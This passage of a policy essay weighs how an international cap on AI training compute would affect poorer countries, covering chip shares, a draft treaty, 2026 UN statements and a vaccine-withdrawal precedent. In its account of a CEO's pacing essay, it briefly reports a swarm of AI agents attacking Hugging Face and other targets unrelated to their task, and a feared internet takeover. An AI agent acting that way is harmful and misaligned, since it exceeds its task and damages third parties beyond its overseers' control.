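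The gains also have to reach people within each country. The formula treats everyone in the poor country as receiving a 4% gain. Suppose instead that the richest tenth have 40% of the country's income and capture the whole gain. Their incomes would rise by 10%, from $10,000 to $11,000, and they should accept a risk of about 2.1%. The other nine-tenths would gain nothing, so they should accept no risk. A minister from the richest tenth could sincerely call for a higher cap and still be wrong about what is good for most of the people he represents.

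Growiec and Prettner have a similar worry about the frontier states. They expect that a few political leaders or company heads will decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems, and that these people are unusually willing to take risks. Competition may also push them into a gamble they would rather avoid. Their choices could then be much riskier than rich or poor citizens would want.

Häggström would deal with this by asking people. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he thinks requiring everyone to agree would be too much, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. More than four in five people live in low- and middle-income countries, so they would make up most of the voters. Häggström suspects that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in return for the prospect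 of living to 1,000, but he cites no survey.

### What people say about AI

Polls find more enthusiasm for AI in many poorer countries. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to make society better rather than worse, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative.

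The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) surveyed people in 21 countries. In those with low or medium human development, a measure that combines income, health and education, about 70% expected AI to make them more productive within a year, according to The Star's *Developing nations expect AI productivity boost soon, UN finds* (2025). That is so soon that they can hardly have been thinking of models that a future cap would prevent. UNDP's *A matter of choice* lists samples of about 1,000 people per country, including Bangladesh, Comoros, Nigeria and Pakistan. Interviewers reached most of them by phone, which leaves out people without one, who are often the poorest.

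Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and shows a less consistent pattern across income levels. Overall, more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Concern was highest in the United States and lowest in South Korea, which are both rich, so income is clearly not the only thing that shapes opinion. Concern was nearly as low in India, but Brazil was among the most worried countries, even though Brazilians were among the most hopeful in the Public First poll. The two polls asked different questions, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel uneasy about it.

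Not all experts and campaigners from poorer countries want to go faster. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Centre on AI Governance, said, "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," according to Devex's *The Global South demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026). She also asked whose idea of the pace of change people were listening to.

These polls don't measure how much danger people would accept. A Nigerian who is hopeful about AI may think a catastrophe is very unlikely, may expect large benefits, or may be poor enough to take a serious risk for a modest benefit. Only the last would be evidence that safety is a luxury good. A pollster could test for it by asking whether people would accept a 1% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 4% higher income for life, then varying both numbers. People often struggle with questions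 about small probabilities, so the answers would need careful interpretation, but they would be better evidence of what cap poorer countries should want than polls about hope and worry.

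## Would a cap preserve the lead of the United States and China?

A cap can make a country poorer than it would otherwise have been and still improve its position relative to other countries. In the two-country example, a very strict cap costs the poor country $100 a head and the rich one $5,000, so the rich country stays 20 times as rich as the poor one instead of becoming 21 times as rich. Governments care about such comparisons because relative strength matters in trade talks, spying and war. For example, if a rival's AI improves, a country's existing defences against cyberattacks can become useless.

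Whether a cap would preserve the lead of the United States and China depends mostly on what the agreement does with existing models and whether it also stops research. A cap could keep countries in their current order, or it could halt the leaders while everyone else catches up.

### A leader and a follower

Suppose the leader's best model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the follower's took 10^24, a gap of 100 times. An agreement caps training at 10^25 FLOP. The follower can now train a model with ten times the compute of its old one, but the leader can't train a model with more compute than its existing one. If the leader keeps that model, the gap falls to 10 times and stays there. If the agreement withdraws models above the cap, the gap can close.

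Without a cap, the gap depends on how fast each country's training runs grow. If the leader's runs grow fourfold a year and the follower's only double, a 100-fold gap widens to 400-fold after two years. If the follower's grow sixfold a year instead, it narrows to about 44-fold.

| Case | Leader's best model (FLOP) | Follower's best model (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^24 | 100 |
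| Cap of 10^25, old models stay in use | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 |
| Cap of 10^25, larger models withdrawn | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| Cap of 10^24, old models stay in use | 10^26 | 10^24 | 100 |
| No cap, after two years of fourfold and twofold growth | 1.6 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^24 | 400 |

If the leader keeps its old models, a stricter cap preserves more of its lead. The follower has already reached 10^24, so a cap there would stop it from catching up, while a cap of 10^26 could eventually let it do so. A follower that cared only about relative position should therefore want the cap set at the level the leader has reached, and would have a reason to oppose a very strict cap even if it expected little extra income from larger models.

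Under a cap, a country behind in compute could still catch up in ability. If research continues and training becomes three times as efficient each year, the follower's new 10^25 models would match the leader's old 10^26 model after about two years. The leader could use the better methods too, but its new models would face the same cap, so the two countries would end up level. A hundredfold gap in compute would take about four years to close. The follower would have to learn the methods, though, and companies often keep them secret. A research ban would prevent the follower from catching up this way, so a lead that might have lasted only a few years could last as long as the agreement.

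### A lower cap is cheaper to reach

The best argument that a cap would help other countries catch up is that a lower cap makes the largest permitted training run cheaper. Based on the figures in the draft from Scher and colleagues, 100 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. If the cap were ten times higher, a run at the cap would need ten times as many chips to finish in the same time.

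| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in four months | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 100 | $3 million |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | 10,000 | $310 million |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | $3.1 billion |

A project also needs engineers, data, electricity and many trial runs, so these figures understate the full cost. Still, dozens of countries could afford 1,000 chips, while very few could afford to compete without a cap. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, on a cluster of chips worth $20.6 billion. Under a strict cap, many more countries could afford to build the best new models, even if the leaders kept better old ones.

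### Where the chips are

The United States has most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went there and about 10% went to China. The remaining 18% or so went to all other countries, so the United States received roughly 75 times as much per person as they did.

The American share is also growing. The United States accounted for 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects the trend to continue, according to *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (IANS, 2026).

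Other estimates give different shares but rank the countries in the same order. An older estimate from Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May 2025 and described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), that estimate came from a list of known clusters that covered only 10–20% of world capacity. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports that a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts the American share at 46% and China's at 21%, and expects China's to reach 30% by 2030. His figures are for computing capacity in general, which may explain much of the difference.

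These figures mostly measure where the chips are, not who controls them. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is in other countries. A government that hosts an American company's data centre has some legal power over it but can't simply decide to train a national model there.

Still, the shortage of compute outside the United States and China matters less under a strict cap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If 18% of that is outside the two countries, all other countries together have about 3 million, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs only a thousand for four months.

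A follower's shortage of chips would matter again as soon as the cap ended. Under a cap of 10^25 operations, a follower with 1,000 chips could match anyone's new models, but without it, a leader with a million chips could train models with a thousand times as much compute in the same time. The follower could therefore fall behind again unless it had also used the cap period to build data centres and power stations.

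### The American lead over China

A cap would affect the United States and China unequally. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In 2025 they thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. Under a shared cap, American companies would keep whatever advantage their existing models gave them, but they could no longer use their much larger supply of chips to build better models.

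That would be a considerable relief for China, which is short of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. China has made up some of the shortage by smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute.

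The draft would require China to declare its large clusters, including any with smuggled chips, but not to give them up. China could even find it easier to buy chips, because the draft presumes approval for sales between members. For that to happen, the United States would first have to relax its own export controls, which the draft does not require.

A cap could therefore weaken the American lead over China while preserving the lead that both have over everyone else.

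### Two countries in charge

The draft lets existing models stay in use, but members can't use a model they didn't train unless its owner agrees. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the owner of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would keep a hundredfold lead in compute over any new model, and some of the strongest models of 2026 may have used more than 10^26. The research ban would stop better methods from closing the gap.

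A country without a frontier model could still take a public model such as DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about four times as much compute as the cap allows, and add up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. Its position would depend mainly on how good the public models were when the agreement began.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Other members could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore. Every three years, the Council would invite all members to a conference to review how the agreement was working. Some governments already complain that a few gatekeepers control AI, and these rules would do little to reassure them.

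The Council can admit new members. Scher and colleagues expect these to be states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". France or India might meet that description, but Senegal hardly does. They argue that the agreement cannot work without the two leading powers and that a small group can respond faster. Without an agreement, American and Chinese companies would make many of the same decisions with even less input from other countries. Only Council members would pay the regular budget, so a poor country outside the Council would get the inspections for free.

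The rules on training are harder on newcomers, because any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors could not take data away from the site, but the technical body would tell the United States and China everything it learned about the run. A Brazilian company would need permission from the governments of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. American companies would also need a Chinese inspector's approval, so the rule treats the United States and China equally, but it gives no other country the same power over them.

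A similar imbalance affects inspections of suspected cheating. Any member could request one, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously, so either the United States or China could block it. Other countries would have to rely on the two to watch each other. That may work well while they remain rivals, but it would fail if they agreed to cheat together.

### What the chip rules mean for small countries

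Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. This might change little for a country with one large data centre, but a country with a dozen university clusters of 30 chips each could have to build a secure site and move most of its capacity there. Every later transfer would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

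*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) divides countries into three groups: the "Compute North", which has enough infrastructure to develop AI; the "Compute South", which has infrastructure mainly for running it; and the "Compute Desert", which has no meaningful capacity. A country in the Compute Desert would have almost nothing to declare, so the consolidation rule would have little effect on it at first. The rules on buying chips would matter more if it wanted to leave that group.

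Countries in the agreement could usually buy chips, while those outside it would usually be refused. But the Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". If most new chips replaced old ones, countries that already had many would keep most of the world's supply. A country that wanted to make its own chips would need both Council members to approve the equipment, and they would first consider the risk that the country might leave the agreement.

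A country that left the agreement would lose a lot, because it would have to give a year's notice and either send its large clusters abroad or disable them. This rule formally applies to every country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply.

### Countries that build their own models

Abecassis and colleagues call countries with substantial AI talent and resources "bridge powers". They argue that if a bridge power buys American or Chinese AI, the seller's government could restrict access or exploit the buyer's data, but if it avoids foreign AI, its economy and army could fall behind. They recommend that bridge powers build frontier models together, because none can afford to keep up alone.

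France would have the most to lose under a strict cap. The French company Mistral trained its 2024 model Large 2 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to outside estimates. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Mistral could keep offering Large 2, but an entirely new model could use only a twentieth as much compute. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow a new model to use about 50 times as much compute as Large 2.

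European governments would also lose much of the reason for building their largest data centres. The European Union plans five "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If the chips were as fast as H100s, one site could complete the largest training run allowed under a 10^24 cap in less than three hours. The sites could still run models for European users, but Europe would need far fewer chips to train its own models.

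The United Arab Emirates has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, having trained the model's 180 billion weights on 3.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the strictest cap. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call Mistral and the Emirati company G42 "second-rate" model providers. If that is fair, a cap that let existing models stay in use would make it hard for either company to improve its rank.

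India is the only poorer country of the three. By late 2025, its government's AI programme had made about 38,000 AI chips available to domestic developers, including Sarvam AI, which it chose to build an Indian language model. If even a tenth of those chips matched an H100 and worked together, they could finish a 10^24 run in about three days. A cap would therefore do little to stop India from building a modest model in Hindi or Tamil, but it would remove the option of using India's engineers and growing economy to compete at the frontier later. Indian ministers may value that option even if they doubt India would succeed.

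The research ban could hurt all three more than the compute limit would. Countries with fewer chips have to compete through better methods, as DeepSeek did. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of them now work for American companies, so the figure overstates what bridge powers could use today. But talent is one of their few advantages, and the ban would stop them from using it to make up for their shortage of chips.

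### Countries that only buy access

Most countries will never train a large model, whatever the cap. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and using the model to printing copies, each of which adds to the cost. A country that only buys access to models has no training project for a cap to stop. It cares about the price, whether the model works in its languages, and whether the seller can cut it off.

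Suppose $80 of the poor country's $100 gain in the two-country example comes from existing models that it rents from abroad, and $20 would come from models above the cap. The cap then costs each person $20. Losing access to the existing models would cost $80, so a one-in-four chance of losing it has an expected cost of $20, the same as the cap. A government in that position could sensibly accept a strict cap in return for guaranteed access, or reject a looser cap without that guarantee.

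Competition between the United States and China already gives buyers some protection. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, notes that data centres with American chips also help Chinese models spread. He treats this as a problem for American policy, but a customer in Kenya or Indonesia can use the competition to get a better price, or switch if one supplier withdraws.

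A strict cap could weaken buyers' protection against high prices by keeping new competitors out. If only American and Chinese companies may use models above the limit, and nobody else may train one as good, those companies can charge more without attracting a rival. Models with publicly released weights would restrain prices because their owners can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Buyers could therefore benefit a great deal if developers release their best models' weights before an agreement begins, although those releases would make misuse harder to prevent.

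## What have governments said about slowing AI?

According to Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, 128 delegations raised AI at the United Nations in September 2026, compared with five in 2022 (reported by Dunya News). Leaders of poorer countries mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks by eleven governments, and none of the remarks mentions a limit on training compute. They are much better evidence of what a government fears losing than of which cap it would want.

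### The debate from July to November

Governments held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by warning that AI was spreading faster than even its builders could keep up with, according to The News International's *UN Chief warns AI is outpacing the world's ability to govern it* (2026). Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026) adds that he worried that so few countries and companies held power over the technology.

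The debate about the speed of AI development intensified on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was alarmed that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

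Amodei proposed three steps to pace AI progress. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan is therefore much milder than the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, and a government could easily support his plan and reject the treaty.

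Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei wrote that the United States could slow the pace without losing its lead. Chinese officials therefore had reason to see the plan as a way to protect American supremacy.

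Some Americans were suspicious too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in his own company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and by the end of the month he had called such concerns a "hoax". At that year's G7 summit, his government had also opposed multilateral agreements that might weaken America's industrial advantage, the trade publication Capacity reported.

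The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi around the time Amodei published his essay. Their declaration asked for access, safety and cooperation, and promised training in digital skills. It proposed no restraint on frontier development, according to Mithun MK (2026) in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a newspaper column that criticises the leaders for the omission. China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed at the summit that members work together on open-source AI and large language models.

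On 21 September, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to explore a new international institution. Four days later, 26 countries had signed, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

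The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, with Altman and Amodei attending. The United States rejected international controls and China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Most of the speeches by poorer countries come from that session or the General Assembly debate that week.

On 9 November, a group of governments and companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for legislation.

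### What each government is afraid of losing

| Government | Loss it stressed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Norway and co-signatories | Human control over AI | Testing, common standards and perhaps an international institution |
| Pakistan | Access to the technology | Decisions in UN forums open to every country |
| Bangladesh | Ground to countries that have AI | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
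| Nigeria | Benefits for health, farming and schools | Freedom to pursue them |
| Argentina | Innovation | No regulation in advance |
| India | Control over its own AI industry | The right to build its own models |
| Barbados, South Africa | Influence over the rules | A share in writing them |
| DR Congo | Influence, and a place as more than a user | A share in writing the rules, and a fund to build capacity |
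| United States | Its industrial advantage | No international controls |

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to the common claim that a strict cap harms poorer countries while a loose one harms everybody. He told the Security Council that the risks of uncontrolled AI "would be borne by all", but warned that pacing AI should not become "a new form of gatekeeping". He said a safety agenda could turn into "a strategy of technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace and used restrictions to hold others back. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) has the fullest account of the speech.

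Dar said that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, but he objected to a few countries setting limits for the rest. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might satisfy him if it applied equally to everyone, while a looser cap of 10^27 FLOP that let American and Chinese officials approve other countries' projects would be the gatekeeping he described. If this reading is right, Pakistan would care more about the rules around a cap than about its level.

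In 2026, the US government used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order even covered foreigners living in the United States, according to the European AI Forum, which responded by calling for a summit on European technological sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the suspension as brief and says it confirmed European worries about depending on American AI. Since one American order could cut off users in Germany and France, the governments of Pakistan and Bangladesh have good reason to want a firm guarantee of access.

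Nigeria warned that fear of AI might keep it from the technology's benefits. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima said on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. He accepted that AI could be used in war, but also expected it to transform healthcare, education, agriculture, governance and productivity. Nigeria's own evidence only partly supports a complaint about a cap, because the Nigerian students who improved their English used GPT-4, which a cap that began now would not take away. Tinubu would need to show that the next gains depend on larger models. He may be right for some medicines or crops, but Shettima gave no evidence of this in the quoted remarks.

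Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also opposed early regulation, objecting to giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised AI companies tax incentives and limited liability, probably to attract them to Argentina. If he succeeds, Argentina would lose investment as well as better models under a strict cap.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. Almost any international cap, even a high one, would conflict with this principle because it would let other countries forbid an Indian training run. No Indian company is likely to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, so a cap at that level would have little practical effect on India, while a cap of 10^24 would stop India from competing at the frontier.

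Barbados, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo) were most concerned about who writes the rules. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, asked for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries should not become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund for building capacity. These demands are compatible with a strict cap or a loose one. A government might use its influence to lower the cap if it expects its people to suffer most from a pandemic, or to raise it if it expects to miss out on new medicines.

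South Africa and DR Congo both linked AI to their minerals, perhaps to remind others that the AI industry needs African minerals. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but this probably gives it little leverage over a treaty on AI training, because manufacturers use most of that cobalt in batteries and can switch to battery designs that need none.

### How broad is the support for controls?

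The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call put the danger first. They include William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, so support for caution is not limited to rich countries. The text includes a promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits", which may have made it easier for Ruto and Ramaphosa to support it. South Africa's government could, without contradicting itself, sign the call and three days later demand an African role in making the rules.

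The launch list is not very representative, though. The 20 countries that signed alongside the European Commission have about 6% of the world's people. None is a low-income country, and none is in South Asia or Latin America. Britain, France and India were also missing at launch. More countries joined later, but without the two frontier states, the signatories cannot impose testing on most of the companies that train the largest models.

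The call also asks governments only to "explore" an institution, so signing it did not commit these leaders to obey one. Kenya has not agreed to a cap that would delay any particular benefit, and Germany has not agreed to pay for one. Their signatures are good evidence that they take the risk seriously, but reveal little about how much income or growth they would give up to reduce it.

### Has any government named a number?

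The call comes closest to proposing a compute cap when it suggests that the new institution could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". It doesn't specify which capabilities would count or how to measure them. Such a threshold also wouldn't translate into a compute cap, because a small training run might produce a more dangerous system than a large one.

Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a few lines from each speech, and some governments may have said more in private. Still, if a president had proposed banning training above 10^25 FLOP, it would have made headlines. European Union law sets a compute threshold, but crossing it only triggers extra duties.

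The most concrete figures in the debate came from a company, Anthropic. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treated that delay as the main news in Amodei's second essay.

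Amodei's waiting period would spread the losses differently from a training cap. It restricts only how a company uses a new model in its own research, so a clinic in Nairobi could start using the model at once. The clinic would lose out only later, because the next model would take longer to arrive. If companies waited 90 days once per generation, and a generation otherwise took a year, progress would slow by at most a fifth. Under a fixed cap with a research ban, the best new models would stop improving. Governments that could accept the waiting period might therefore find a strict cap unacceptable.

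Diplomats may also have good reasons to avoid naming a number. Kenya, Germany and Singapore can all agree that a threshold should exist, but once a figure is proposed, they can see who would lose from it. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out Mistral's largest model of 2024, while a cap of 10^27 would probably not have stopped any training in Europe or Africa. Many governments also lack the experts to judge which of these levels is safer. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which would be useful before any serious negotiation over a number.

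### Old demands in a new debate

Some of these positions are older than the calls for pacing. In September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said, "AI must not become a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly," according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. At the same event, an Indian official asked governments to make the benefits of AI accessible to all (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

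These demands are old, which suggests that the governments didn't invent a grievance to resist pacing. But if a government asks for technology transfer whatever the subject, its request is weak evidence about the effects of a cap. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, wanted affordable technology and training because his country is poor, and he would presumably have wanted them even if Amodei had never written his essay.

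Governments also have an incentive to exaggerate their losses from a cap. In the two-country example, AI would raise incomes in the poor country by $100 per person. Suppose again that $80 comes from existing models and $20 from models above a strict cap. In a country of 50 million people, the cap would cost $1 billion a year, but a minister who claimed that it blocked the whole gain could ask for $5 billion in compensation. Very few outsiders could disprove the claim, because estimates for the poorest countries are so uncertain.

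Officials in frontier states who want to avoid a treaty have reason to overstate the damage to their own industry, or to deny that there is any danger to prevent, as Trump does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei supports three American bills on chips and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That argument may reassure Congress, but it gives Pakistan another reason to worry about gatekeeping.

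### China's two roles

China trains frontier models but also presents itself as a champion of countries that do not. It is setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan was a founding member. He said the initiative would help develop AI "for good, and for all".

Xi's offer of open-source AI addresses a real fear of being cut off, because neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off a copy that a company in Lagos had downloaded. A country that worries more about access than about having the best model could value that more than a promise in a treaty. Open models also win customers and influence for China, so Xi's offer could be both generous and self-interested.

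A cap would force China to choose between these roles more openly. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give China a veto shared with the United States, which Chinese diplomats would have trouble defending to governments that had joined WAICO to escape American control. China could instead ask for votes for everyone, but it would then lose some of its own power over the rules. Its call for "shared global governance" is compatible with either choice.

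Pakistan seems to be keeping its options open. Dar joined the Chinese initiative but also wanted the main decisions made under the UN, with all countries taking part. Membership of both gives Pakistan an alternative if one of them ends up serving a single power.

### How the expected loss shapes the demand

A government that expected to lose future benefits would ask for a higher cap or an exemption. Nobody in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection asked for either, probably because no cap exists. An exemption would help India, which has engineers and thousands of chips, but a country that cannot train a large model would gain almost nothing unless someone else could use the exemption on its behalf.

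Countries that depend on models built by others would do better to demand guaranteed access. In the example, a treaty that removed a 10% chance of losing the existing models would be worth $8 a year to each person (10% of $80), offsetting two-fifths of the $20 lost to the cap.

Money would suit governments that doubt they would benefit from better access because they lack electricity, teachers or engineers. DR Congo's support for a capacity fund and Bangladesh's request for skills training are both consistent with this. But neither government described such help as compensation for a slowdown, and a capacity fund would be useful with or without a cap.

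Votes matter most to governments that don't trust the other promises. Guterres compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both. A country with a real vote could object if the frontier states cut off its access, stopped paying into a fund or refused to raise a cap that proved too strict. It could also demand a tighter cap if the risk grew, so a vote is worth having even for a government that doesn't know what level is safe.

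MK's column combines several of these demands. He wants India to propose a temporary pacing agreement with independent inspectors and a fixed review date. He argues that India should also insist on wider access, public computing and models in local languages, because otherwise a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". This is a columnist's proposal, not Indian policy, but it shows that someone can want a slowdown and take the objections of poorer countries seriously.

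Governments will have another chance to state specific positions at the second UN Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The most revealing question for Pakistan or Nigeria would be whether it would accept a strict cap in return for guaranteed access to existing models. If a government said yes, its main worry would be exclusion, but if it said no, it would probably be objecting to the level of the cap.

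## Have strict safety rules cost poorer countries more before?

Nigeria's vice president feared that other people's caution could keep a useful technology from Nigerians. Something similar has happened in medicine. In 1999, American health officials stopped recommending a vaccine that had injured a small number of American infants. Children in much poorer countries, who were far more likely to die of the disease it prevented, never got the vaccine. South Africa, which has the best evidence, only partly fits the common account in which malaria came back because rich countries disapproved of DDT, an insecticide that poor countries needed.

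### RotaShield

Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, infects nearly every child by the age of five in rich and poor countries alike, but it seldom kills a child who can get fluids in time. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues, 2003) estimated that it killed about 440,000 children a year, 82% of them in low-income countries. A child's risk of dying from it before the age of five was 1 in 205 in low-income countries and 1 in 48,680 in high-income ones.

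The United States licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, in August 1998. By the following July, doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, a bowel blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked doctors to suspend its use, and on 22 October its advisers withdrew their recommendation, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. About 650,000 children had received the vaccine. One had died and a few dozen had needed surgery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine*.

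Estimates of the risk fell as evidence came in. The CDC first estimated 1 case per 2,500 vaccinated children, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005). *Rotavirus Vaccines, an Update*, a 2003 World Health Organization note, gives a later range of 1 in 4,670 to 1 in 9,474 and reports that international experts eventually agreed on about 1 in 10,000.

The table compares that risk with the danger from the disease. RotaShield prevented almost all hospital stays for rotavirus in the trials before licensing, so the table's figures for rich countries are based on the assumption that it would also have prevented almost all deaths. Vaccines of this type work less well in poor countries. RotaShield prevented about 60% of rotavirus illness in a later trial of 998 African infants, according to BioCentury's *RotaShield*, and the table applies that figure to deaths in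 poor countries.

| Per million children | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths by age five without a vaccine | 21 | 4,900 |
| Deaths the vaccine might prevent | About 20 | About 2,900 |
| Bowel obstructions, at a risk of 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Bowel obstructions, at a risk of 1 in 4,670 | 214 | 214 |

Even if no child in a low-income country could have had surgery and every obstruction had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved between 14 and 29 lives for each death it caused.

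RotaShield's risks and benefits in the United States were more evenly balanced than its withdrawal suggests. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year, which is 5 to 10 per million births. The vaccine had killed one child out of at least 650,000, so it may have prevented slightly more American deaths than it caused, and it would also have prevented most of the 50,000 or more hospital stays each year. But it caused surgical emergencies in healthy infants, American hospitals could nearly always treat rotavirus, and two other companies were already developing vaccines. Schwartz (2012), who read the advisory committee's transcripts and interviewed six former CDC officials and advisers, found that officials were also anxious to preserve public confidence in vaccination as a whole. If parents had started refusing measles vaccine because of RotaShield, the harm could have been much greater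 than anything in the table.

### How an American decision reached Africa and Asia

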